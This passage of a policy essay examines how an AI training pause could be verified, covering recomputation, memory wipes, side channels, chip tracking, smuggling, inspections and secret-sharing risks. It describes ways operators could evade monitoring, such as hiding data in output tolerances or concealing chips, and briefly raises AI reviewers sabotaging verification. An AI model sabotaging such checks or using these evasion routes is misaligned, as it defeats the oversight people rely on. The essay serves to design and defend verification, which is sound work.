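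The difficulty is getting exactly the same answer twice. Chips round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different result, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. Cankaya argued in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that operators can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how they spread the model across the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes constantly, and it is a single number.

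Without exact reruns, auditors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that with current methods an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip busy and the operator controlling every answer, but it shows that a tap is of limited use until the reruns are nearly perfect.

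Some mismatches will be innocent, because a software bug or a cosmic ray can corrupt a result. A party caught cheating will blame one of these causes. Cankaya wanted the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and to agree on an investigation procedure that always concludes that the cause was either error or malice.

Larger tests had begun by mid-2026. According to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm was building a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team publishes the failures as well as the successes. Because it also controls the test plan, its results should be better evidence than MIRI's experiment of whether the equipment can withstand cheating.

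### Wiping the memory

Recomputation checks a rack's outputs, but the rack could still build up the results of forbidden training in its memory. Regular wipes would limit this. If the operator wipes the rack once a day and then reloads the approved model, a rack that can receive 100 KB/s can take in no more than 8.6 GB of unapproved data from outside between wipes.

Auditors can't rely on the operator's word that a machine's memory has been erased. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test in which the auditor sends the machine a short random number. The machine uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers, each of which depends on earlier ones, until they fill the memory and leave no room for anything else. The auditor then asks for the numbers stored at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

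The time limit exposes cheating. The processor in Amodo's trial could perform about 40,900 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, and Amodo arranged the series so that replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536 steps. A machine that had kept something else in that part of its memory couldn't reply in time.

Amodo Design first tried wiping memory this way on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and filled more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. It then measured the speed on a server with H200 chips and scaled the result up to one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system. It estimated that wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes.

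Disks were much slower. A 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s soon slowed to a small fraction of that, and filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours, a figure that is widely repeated. Nobody has timed a wipe of a whole rack. Writing to several drives at once could make the wipe much faster, as could moving the disks out of the racks.

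Some discussion of the trial also mentions more than 100 TB left unwiped in a rack. Nobody measured this either. The figure is the total spare memory in the rack's solid-state drives, which ordinary software can't reach. Amodo expects less than 1 GiB to remain once it has built a minimal operating system for the purpose. The larger figure matters only if the operator might have tampered with the drives, but an auditor checking a rival state would have to assume that this was possible.

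The longer a wipe takes, the less often an operator can do one without losing too much serving time. Suppose the operator accepts losing a tenth of that time. If a wipe takes 24 hours, the operator could wipe each rack every ten days, and 86 GB could arrive between wipes at 100 KB/s. If a wipe takes 43 minutes, the operator could wipe each rack about every seven hours, and only 2.6 GB could arrive between wipes. That is far too little for a new frontier model, but it could be enough for a compact set of changes to an existing one.

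### Sealing the building

Data can also leave a machine without a network cable, through the radio signals and sound it gives off or through signals sent along the power lines. Security researchers have known about these routes, called side channels, for decades.

Cankaya thought it unrealistic to eliminate side channels completely and proposed keeping them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, leaking a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. Shielded enclosures and power-line filters weaken the signals, and noise transmitters can mask much of what remains.

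Governments already seal rooms this way to protect secrets, but the best power filters are specialist products, mostly assembled and tested by hand. Equipping dozens of data centers would require simpler designs that factories can make in large numbers.

A sealed inference-only cluster still needs inspectors, because someone can carry a disk out through the door or connect an extra cable during repairs. Cankaya's system relies on continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which machines they touch, plus random inspections of the equipment.

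### Reinforcement learning is the hard case

Bandwidth limits work best against pre-training and are much less reliable against reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, chips don't need to exchange gradients while the model attempts a task, and only a small part of the work changes the weights. If a lab kept even a few percent of its chips outside the monitored clusters, limits on the rest might barely slow its reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledged that their mechanism might not be effective against reinforcement learning and left the question for later work.

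Slowing reinforcement learning substantially would probably take at least one of these:

- proof that approved inference accounts for more than 95% of the computing in the cluster;
- memory wipes every few minutes;
- recomputation so exact that less than 0.01% of the output could hide other data.

None of these is available yet. Current recomputation leaves room for hidden data in roughly 0.5% of the output, about fifty times too much. The fastest estimated wipe takes 43 minutes, at least ten times too slow. The 95% figure may be the most achievable, because auditors who can rerun the recorded work can also estimate how many accelerator-hours it needed and compare that with what the cluster had available. Idle capacity would still have to be explained, because customers don't keep every chip busy at night.

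All three thresholds also depend on how labs train models today. If AI systems are doing much of the research by the time of a pause, they may find training methods that need far less communication, and the thresholds would then have to be stricter.

### How long would it take?

Published estimates range from weeks to years, largely because they describe different equipment and start the clock at different points.

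The shortest estimate is for software that measures or limits traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin thought an engineering team could deploy it with a couple of person-weeks of work. This assumes that the operator cooperates, that its own staff install the software, and that the auditors believe its reports.

Cankaya and colleagues expected a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration version of the traffic-fingerprinting device. This would be one working device, probably attached to a single server. Attacking it to find weaknesses, fixing them and manufacturing the device in quantity would take longer.

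Cankaya wrote that the time to deploy a verification system should be "measured in weeks or months, not years". This is a design requirement, not a forecast. It assumes engineers have already finished and tested the system and suppliers can quickly increase production.

With a year's notice, operators could almost certainly remove the fast cables and install limiters that they don't control. They could probably also have recomputation working, though perhaps not accurately enough to stop reinforcement learning. They are less likely to have frequent memory wipes working. The harder methods have come to look more feasible as people have worked on them. Recomputation and checks on what a machine holds in memory now look feasible even at short notice. These are judgments about what engineers could build, and no published prototype has met the thresholds above.

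*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, reportedly gives a longer estimate of one to two years. That estimate seems reasonable if well-funded teams start from today's prototypes and the data centers cooperate, but optimistic if work continues at its recent pace. According to *Fides*, an open-source software version of one of these taps, Amodo reviewed 17 engineering projects that the plan's approach requires and found only four active. Most of the others had not started or were not on track.

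New chips with verification built in would take longer still. Cankaya noted that AI hardware takes years to develop, and that no accepted method exists to prove that nobody sabotaged a chip during manufacture. Most recent proposals therefore rely on equipment that technicians can add to existing data centers.

A lab with 100,000 chips would need about 780 limiters or taps if it installed one for each group of 128 chips, or 12,500 if it installed one for each eight-chip server. Technicians could install 780 devices in a few weeks if the devices existed, but supplying every frontier lab would require a production line.

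### Switching the chips off

A government that has made no preparations can still order labs to cut the power. Chips can't train a model without electricity, so nobody has to read logs or judge what a job was for.

A shutdown is also easy to check. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts at full load, so the power company would notice at once if it shut down or restarted. Inspectors could seal the breakers and count the servers to make sure nobody moves them.

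Customers would lose the service too, including hospitals and companies that depend on it, and safety research on the lab's own models would stop. A government might accept this for a few days in an emergency, but pressure to grant exceptions would grow quickly.

A partial shutdown would be easier to sustain. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a lab uses 19% of its compute to serve customers. Such a lab with 100,000 chips could switch off 81,000 and keep its service running. At the rates used earlier, the remaining 19,000 would need about five months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, compared with one month for the full cluster. But they could still reach the 10²⁴ limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about a day and a half. A partial shutdown therefore delays the largest runs but doesn't show what the remaining chips are doing.

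Another crude option is to unplug the fast cables between groups of chips. The chips could still serve customers, although some large models would run less efficiently, and inspectors could confirm the change by looking. This isn't enough by itself to prevent large training runs, because the ordinary network in a modern data center is also fast, but it would make them slower and more conspicuous while engineers prepare proper limits.

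### One schedule

The table below assumes a government orders its own labs to pause under late-2026 conditions, with today's prototypes and no trained inspectors. A pause between rival states would add months of negotiation to the first two columns. The entries cover only chips the government knows about. Entries marked S rest on a published estimate or a recorded case, and entries marked I are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

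| | Inspection | Inference-only conversion | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Labs preserve their logs, but no outsider has read them (I) | No assurance (I) | No training on any chip without power (I) |
| Month 1 | Outsiders can be at work inside a willing lab (S) and could spot a frontier-sized run (I) | Labs can run their own software limiters (S); technicians have unplugged fast cables at a few sites (I) | Inspectors have counted and sealed idle servers at the largest sites (I) |
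| Month 3 | Inspectors may have a legal right to enter unwilling labs and can account for most accelerator-hours (I) | One demonstration tap may exist (S); large sites have lost their fast cables, which makes ordinary pre-training there difficult (I) | Still strong for sealed chips, but exceptions for important customers are likely (I) |
| Month 12 | A partly staffed inspectorate would probably catch large runs but miss many small experiments (I) | The early end of the estimate attributed to *AI 2040* (S); independent limiters and edge taps work at many sites (I) | Strong only for the chips that remain off, probably a minority by now (I) |
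| Month 24 | A full inspectorate can examine post-training and much of the research, with a lot of judgment (I) | The late end of that estimate (S); taps, recomputation and sealing cover most known sites if the pilots succeeded (I) | Little change, unless the government has kept the chips off (I) |

Choussat and Khoja were right that inspections can begin sooner than reliable inference-only verification, probably by most of a year. The advantage is smaller for pre-training, because technicians can unplug cables at about the time the first inspectors arrive. It lasts longer for reinforcement learning and research, where the technical methods are weakest.

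The options also work well in sequence. A government could switch off the chips that don't serve customers on the first day and have technicians unplug the fast cables over the following weeks. It could then let a lab restart more of its chips as inspectors confirm that each group has a working limiter. Labs would have a good reason to cooperate, because delays would keep expensive chips idle.

Preparation would change the inference-only column more than the others. If a government had already paid for the testing and stored several thousand finished devices, much of what the table shows at month 12 could happen by month 3.

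## What inspectors would miss

Inspectors stationed at a lab in Shenzhen could account for every accelerator-hour in the building and still not know about a data center in the next province. They could also miss violations inside the lab if it falsified its records, the work was too small to notice, or AI agents produced more than anyone could read.

| Cause | Warning sign | Remedy | What remains |
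|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Chipmakers sold more chips than inspectors can find | Chip tracking, satellite images, power data, intelligence | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Records under the cheat's control | The lab's records conflict with evidence from abroad | Inspectors' own meters, protected witnesses | A state that controls most of the other evidence too |
| Research that needs few chips | Models improve more than the declared work can explain | Interviews, research monitoring, criminal penalties | Most small experiments |
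| Too much AI-generated work | The backlog of unread code and logs grows | AI reviewers, limits on how much agents produce | Mistakes that the AI reviewers share |

### Chips that nobody has declared

To find hidden chips, somebody has to know how many chips exist and where they went.

Epoch AI estimated that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. If inspectors found, for illustration, 98.5% of the 20 million, they would still miss the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. The largest data center in Epoch AI's records had about that much computing power in June 2025.

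At the rates used earlier (10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization), the missing chips could do a great deal in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ operations

That is enough for nine training runs of 10²⁶ operations. The chips would finish the first in less than ten days. They would take a little over two hours to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

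The total has also grown since 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that pace held through 2026, the total would now be about 50 million H100-equivalents, and the same percentage missing would be 750,000.

| Share of chips located | Missing from 20 million | Operations in 90 days | Missing from 50 million | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
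| 90% | 2,000,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 5,000,000 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 750,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 99.5% | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 250,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 50,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

These are upper limits. Many of the missing chips would be broken, in storage or spread among thousands of small owners, and nobody could train a single model on all of them. But a government that set out to hide chips would keep them together and in working order.

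The country where the missing chips are located also matters. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If inspectors missed 1.5% of the chips in each country, about 216,000 of the 20 million chips would be unaccounted for in the United States and about 30,000 in China, so Beijing would have more reason to complain. If all 300,000 missing chips were in China, they would be about 15% of the Chinese total. The worldwide percentage would be the same in both cases, so an agreement should set a target for each country.

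### Counting from the factory

Choussat and Khoja argued in AI Frontiers that governments could check for hidden chips because few companies make chips. Governments could force the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records, compare the totals with the compute that labs have declared, and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution.

Scher and Thiergart also preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find, especially if a cheater splits a large run among many small sites. Inspectors would first locate each chip, then use cameras to check that it stays there.

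Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. These companies would struggle to hide a large data center from their own auditors and power suppliers. But the other 29% is 5.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly 20 times the number missing in the example.

Public sales estimates are far too rough for inspectors to detect a missing 1.5%. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the database leaves out some manufacturers and doesn't subtract retired chips. Inspectors would need serial numbers from the makers. They would also need to see each dead chip, since an owner could otherwise report a working one as scrapped.

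The producers' records are most useful when the suspected cheat can't alter them. Nvidia is an American company that has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so its records are a good check on what China has imported. China would have less reason to trust them as a check on the United States. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, has its chips made in China. Foreign inspectors would have to work inside Chinese chip factories to count those, which Choussat and Khoja's lab-inspection proposal doesn't cover. Their argument relies on chip supply being concentrated, so it gets weaker as China makes more of its own chips.

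Future chips could help by reporting their location. In the method Scher and Thiergart described, servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of that server, because no signal can make a longer round trip in that time. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and someone who extracts the key could make another machine answer from the approved place.

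Satellite images and power data work best for finding large sites. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. A site with 300,000 H100s would need about 420 megawatts, along with cooling equipment and a substation that are hard to disguise. A site with 3,000 would need about 4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory.

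Civilian researchers have already mapped many of the large sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 locations. But few of the owners were trying to hide these sites. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and can also look for suspicious purchases, chip rentals and hiring. However, they often can't share their evidence without revealing how they got it, so an accused government can dismiss the charge as invented.

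### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Sales records identify a chip's first buyer but not necessarily its current owner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smuggling was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

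The hearing dealt largely with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang learned of the US investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed didn't want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang says Nvidia followed the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

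Even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong, the episode gives little reason to rely on the seller. Sales ended at least five months after Huang learned of the investigation, while the hidden cluster in the example needs less than ten days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. In his written statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang mentioned a new Nvidia technology, Fleet Intelligence, that helps detect smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". From the first day, a pause agreement could at least treat a chip as missing if its owner won't show it.

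Criminal cases give some idea of the quantities. Quartz (2026) reported that one set of US charges involved $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At perhaps $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

In another case, prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. One was a co-founder, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). If the charges are true, some of the smuggling involved people at a company whose sales records a tracking system would depend on.

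A Chinese company that held smuggled chips when an international pause began would have a reason to hide them even if it meant to obey the pause, because declaring them would mean confessing to a crime under American law. The agreement should probably offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by a deadline. Without an amnesty, inspectors would find hidden chips in many places and couldn't tell which owners were hiding forbidden training.

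A lab can also use chips in another country without importing any. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Inspectors in Shenzhen might find a rental contract or network traffic, but they would have no right to enter the building where the chips are.

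A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS 2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

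"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s. At the rates used above, they would need five to six weeks to reach the draft treaty's limit, so the threshold is reasonably strict. Linked data centers count together, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting the work.

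The licenses could also give an inspectorate a useful list of foreign data centers and the companies behind their customers. The rule applies when a supplier knows about the Chinese customer, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. But it is an American export control, not an agreement with China or Malaysia, so for an international pause, the countries that host the data centers would also have to let inspectors in.

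### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss a large secret program, as the IAEA's nuclear inspectors did in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The material was all there, but thousands of people were working on a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of them worked at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no right to enter.

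The inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the power to go almost anywhere. Intelligence from governments and defectors helped them decide where to look. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying away large parts of the enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

The IAEA then changed what it looked for. In 1992 its governing board reaffirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places. The agency also began taking swabs that can reveal tiny particles of uranium years after work with it has stopped. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a country declares much more of its nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more places, often on 24 hours' notice.

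The IAEA now evaluates a country as a whole, as well as checking whether each site's accounts balance. Its analysts compare the government's declarations with inspection results and outside information such as news, scientific papers and reports from other countries (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). One database collects new public material twice a day, and analysts check each entry by hand.

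These changes still depend on the country's cooperation. When the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty.

A pause agreement that covered only named labs would repeat the weakness of the Iraqi inspections. Inspectors also need a right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right, and the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher noted that no country has ever used it. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement could make requests less dramatic by giving each side, say, twenty visits a year to sites of its choice, without having to give a reason.

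Those visits would have to happen quickly because training, unlike uranium enrichment, leaves no particles behind. If a cheat had already removed the chips, inspectors would find an empty building with an unusually large power supply.

### Records that a government can rewrite

Even if a lab falsifies its logs, inspectors in a domestic pause can check its account against sources it doesn't control. The power company knows how much electricity the lab used, customs officials know what it imported, and former employees can talk to reporters.

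If the host government is helping the lab, much of this evidence is no longer independent. The government can tell the power company what to report and can frighten employees into silence. Ten matching records then provide little more assurance than one, because the same people may have prepared them all.

Inspectors should therefore check the host's records against evidence the host doesn't control. For example, a foreign chipmaker's records may show that it delivered 40,000 chips to a company that declares 34,000. Power meters that the inspectors own and guard can also expose false logs.

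Witnesses are the other source of independent evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considered whistleblower programs and interviews relatively simple to set up, but their effectiveness unclear. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

Scher suggested large rewards for whistleblowers, citing an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggested asylum for a whistleblower's family, which probably matters more than money to someone in an authoritarian country. He proposed having five or more employees from different divisions regularly attest that no forbidden research is under way, so that each of them would have to lie if the attestation were false.

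The host government could weaken even these measures. Scher proposed that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by inspectors. That is a fair protection in ordinary cases, but if the state is running the secret project, its observer would be in the room with the witness. Confidential interviews abroad would be safer, though a government could refuse to let certain people travel, which inspectors should treat as a warning sign.

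### Research that fits in a small room

Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis. A machine of that size draws about 11 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so satellites and power companies can't spot it. Scher called such clusters "effectively undetectable" and knew of no method that could reliably find all of them worldwide.

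More efficient training methods also make hidden chips more useful. If a secret team learns how to train a model with half the computing, it can do with 150,000 hidden chips what previously required 300,000. The team could then do more with the chips inspectors missed, even if the inspectors' counts were as accurate as before.

The best signs of such research probably come from people. Some researchers might keep publishing or organizing conferences out of conviction, and analysts could monitor these much as the IAEA monitors scientific papers. A halt in publishing can also be a sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. An intelligence agency might notice that twenty well-known AI researchers had stopped publishing and moved to the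 same city.

For declared labs, Scher suggested that researchers register their plans in advance, let inspectors review papers before publication and keep records that inspectors can request. An unregistered experiment would then be a violation whatever its purpose. Scher also proposed sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project. These might discourage people from joining a real one.

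Inspections would slow small-scale research, mostly by making it risky and harder to discuss, but they would miss most individual experiments. A researcher can also work on a better algorithm in their head, without running anything.

### More work than people can read

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If the agents' work grew as fast as the spending, a fixed team of inspectors who could read 10% of it at the start of a pause could read 0.16% after six months.

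That pace can't last long, because labs would run out of chips. A steadier measure is the world's capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, the inspectors' share would fall from 10% to about 2% in a year. A pause might slow the growth by keeping newer models out of use, but agents built on existing models could keep multiplying.

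If agents can do a month's worth of experiments over a weekend, inspectors who arrive on Monday will be too late to stop any of them, however fast the inspectors can read.

A growing review backlog is easy to measure, and inspectors should report it as prominently as any suspected violation. AI reviewers can reduce the backlog, but they tend to repeat the same mistakes. Scher added that inspectors would have to make sure these reviewers weren't sabotaging the verification.

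A simpler remedy is to slow the agents down. The agreement could bar a lab from running agents' research code until a reviewer has cleared it, with people checking a random sample. The lab would then have a strong reason to produce code that reviewers can read quickly. But delays would hurt the lab, so it would also press inspectors to approve more code with less scrutiny.

### Could a secret project stay secret?

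Proponents of inspection can accept most of these weaknesses and still argue that a large secret project would fail because too many people would know about it. If each person involved had a 1% chance per year of telling the other side, independently of everyone else, a project of 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a year without a leak. That chance would be 37% with 100 people and 82% with 20.

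The figures depend heavily on that 1%. For most of a decade, Iraq kept inspectors away from a program that employed thousands of people. For 5,000 people to have even a 50% chance of keeping a secret for one year, each can have only about a 0.014% chance of revealing it. Fear can plausibly push the chance that low, and it affects everyone at once, so the leaks wouldn't be independent. AI agents also reduce the number of people a project needs, although people still have to build and run the data center.

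Choussat and Khoja also argued that discovery was likely because AI companies leak so much, through spies, cyberattacks and employees changing jobs, that a country racing ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival. This describes today's commercial labs well, where employees share breakthroughs on internal chat channels. But a military project with a few hundred vetted staff and no internet connection would be much harder to penetrate.

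The risk of being caught can deter a government from cheating even if detection is far from certain, since a government that is caught could lose its chip supplies, face sabotage and see the pause end. If it would gain as much from success as it would lose from getting caught, cheating is a bad bet once the chance of detection exceeds 50%. If it thinks the gain would be nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. Governments that expect advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance may well value success that highly.

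The other side also has to detect the project in time. If it finds a hidden cluster after a year, it may be justified in retaliating, but the violator will already have the model.

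## Protecting secrets while letting inspectors in

Inspectors who look more closely can catch more cheating, but they also learn more that has nothing to do with the pause. A Chinese inspector who reads OpenAI's job logs to check that nobody is training a new model will also find out which experiments worked. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. It gets worse when the information is sensitive and when inspectors see more than they need. It matters less when the other side's spies could find out the same things anyway.

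### What a foreign inspector could learn

Whole-lab access would expose at least five kinds of secrets to a foreign inspector. The table ranks them by how much harm a hostile state could do with them and whether the lab could repair the damage. The ranking is a matter of judgment. For example, a hospital whose records leaked would rank customer data much higher.

| Secret | What an inspector might see | Harm if a rival state learns it | Can the lab undo it? |
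|---|---|---|---|
| Military work | What the armed forces use a model for, and where it fails | Very high, since it could cost lives in a war | Partly, over months or years, by changing systems and plans |
| Training methods | Data recipes, graders, results of experiments | High, since the rival can get the same results with fewer chips | No |
| Security weaknesses | Unpatched software, careless access rules | High, since a thief could take a whole model | Usually within weeks, if nobody has exploited them first |
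| Model designs | The size and layout of a model | Moderate, since the rival saves some trial and error | No, but designs go out of date |
| Customer data | Prompts, documents, contracts | Low for the balance between states, sometimes serious for the customer | No |

Training methods are especially hard to protect because a good one can be short enough to memorize. An inspector could remember a change that halves the cost of a training run and explain it to colleagues at home in an afternoon. Records of failed experiments are valuable too, since a rival who learns what they contain can avoid repeating the experiments. Nobody can memorize a model's weights, which may take up a terabyte, and inspectors don't need a copy. Searches at the door and a ban on personal devices would protect the weights fairly well, unless an inspector noticed a security weakness and told hackers at home about it.

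### The argument that rivals can steal it anyway

Choussat and Khoja argued in AI Frontiers that letting in a rival's inspectors "wouldn't represent much of a change from the status quo" because states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Even if a lab stopped its everyday leaks, a foreign government could still bribe or coerce its staff, exploit flaws in its networking software or plant spyware in its hardware before delivery.

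This works only if a thief can get roughly what an inspector would see, about as quickly. States can steal a great deal. Soviet spies at Los Alamos, for example, sent Moscow a detailed description of the first plutonium bomb. But spies and hackers usually get fragments, and can't be sure that these are current or even genuine. An inspector would see new records every day, could ask the engineers who wrote them what they mean, and would know that the lab faces penalties for falsifying them. This access would help inspectors verify a pause, but it would also let them acquire technology more effectively than spies can.

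The behavior of Chinese companies also suggests that stealing methods is harder than Choussat and Khoja assume. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six of these companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since late 2024, partly through a gray market of proxy services. A company that had Anthropic's training methods would have less reason to do this. This is weak evidence, though, because distillation is cheap, and a government may not share what its spies steal with private companies.

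The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the copied data would be less useful. A lab could similarly plant false material for hackers, but giving false material to inspectors would break the agreement.

Labs' poor security today is also a weak reason to give up on improving it, since a pause of several years would give them time to do so. Choussat and Khoja doubt that any lab could keep out a determined state, and they may be right. But better security would at least make each secret harder to steal, while inspectors would keep learning new ones for as long as the agreement lasted. A third country that wanted American training methods could also try to bribe any of several hundred inspectors who don't work for the lab.

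A training method is worth less while neither side may use it, which counts in favor of Choussat and Khoja's position. Most of the harm from a leak would come after the pause ended, or during it if one side had hidden chips and used the method on them.

The United States would lose more from leaked secrets than China would, because American labs are ahead. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques eventually, but that a lead of a few months could still be an important advantage, especially if AI progress speeds up.

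For a rough idea of what the United States might lose, suppose its labs are nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range, entirely because of better methods. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Nine months of better methods would then be worth about 2.3 times as much computing power (3^0.75). China has received about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. Getting all the American methods would help China about as much as raising that share to nearly a third. That would be a large gain, but the United States would still be well ahead. The gain would be smaller if part of the American lead comes from having more chips.

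China would lose different secrets. Several leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights and describe many of their methods, so American inspectors might learn little from them about training, but could learn much more about smuggled chips and work for the Chinese military.

Choussat and Khoja's argument is therefore fairly strong for ideas that would soon leak anyway, such as the general design of a model, but weak for the newest training methods. The argument concerns companies' trade secrets, so it gives an army no reason to open its own projects to inspectors.

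### How governments reacted to distillation

The dispute over distillation suggests that governments would be unwilling to accept even a small practical loss.

A company that distills a model learns much less than an inspector would, because it sees only the model's outputs, which American labs sell to millions of people. Distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The three US agencies still described it as a threat to American technological leadership and thought the Chinese government probably knew it was happening.

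Washington would probably also assume that whatever Chinese inspectors learned would reach China's armed forces. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers were training defense systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, August 2026).

China's government doesn't accept that distillation is theft. At talks in Chengdu in July, its officials defended the practice as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. On September 9, the day after the American accusations, China's Commerce Ministry called them groundless. It said distillation was a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures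 if the United States acted against Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, added that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

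Inspections would lead to the same argument. If a Chinese lab released an unexpectedly good model a year after inspectors first entered OpenAI, many Americans would assume the inspectors had passed on a method, and China would have no way to prove otherwise. An agreement should therefore specify what each government may do with what its inspectors learn, and who investigates complaints.

### Software that gives one answer

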